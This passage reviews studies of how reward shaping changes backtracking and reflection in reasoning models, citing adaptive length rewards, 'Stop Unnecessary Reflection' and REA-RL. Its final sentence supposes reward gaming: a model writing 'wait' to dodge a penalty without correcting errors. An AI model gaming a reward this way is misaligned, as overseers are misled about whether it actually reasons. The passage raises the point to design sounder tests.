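Studies of written reasoning provide more direct evidence that rewards affect how often models backtrack. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave a model a bonus for correct answers shorter than a target length. During training, backtracking fell from over 30% of the reasoning behaviours they counted to just above 10%, while checking and setting subgoals held steady or rose slightly. Accuracy on the same competition problems rose from 28.9% to 31.5%, so much of the lost backtracking was probably unnecessary. But the analysis did not include a matching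 model trained without the length bonus, and it measured backtracking in the model's own solutions, which may have contained fewer errors to correct as training went on.

Other researchers have rewarded or penalized reflection directly. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalizes it by an amount that depends on how complex the problem is. *REA-RL* (2025) instead deducts up to 1 point when words such as "wait", "check" and "but" are unusually rare, to prevent a length reward from producing short answers with no reflection. Training copies of one model with each rule would be a useful test of incentives, but researchers would need to count corrected errors, because a model can write "wait" often enough to avoid the deduction without correcting anything.
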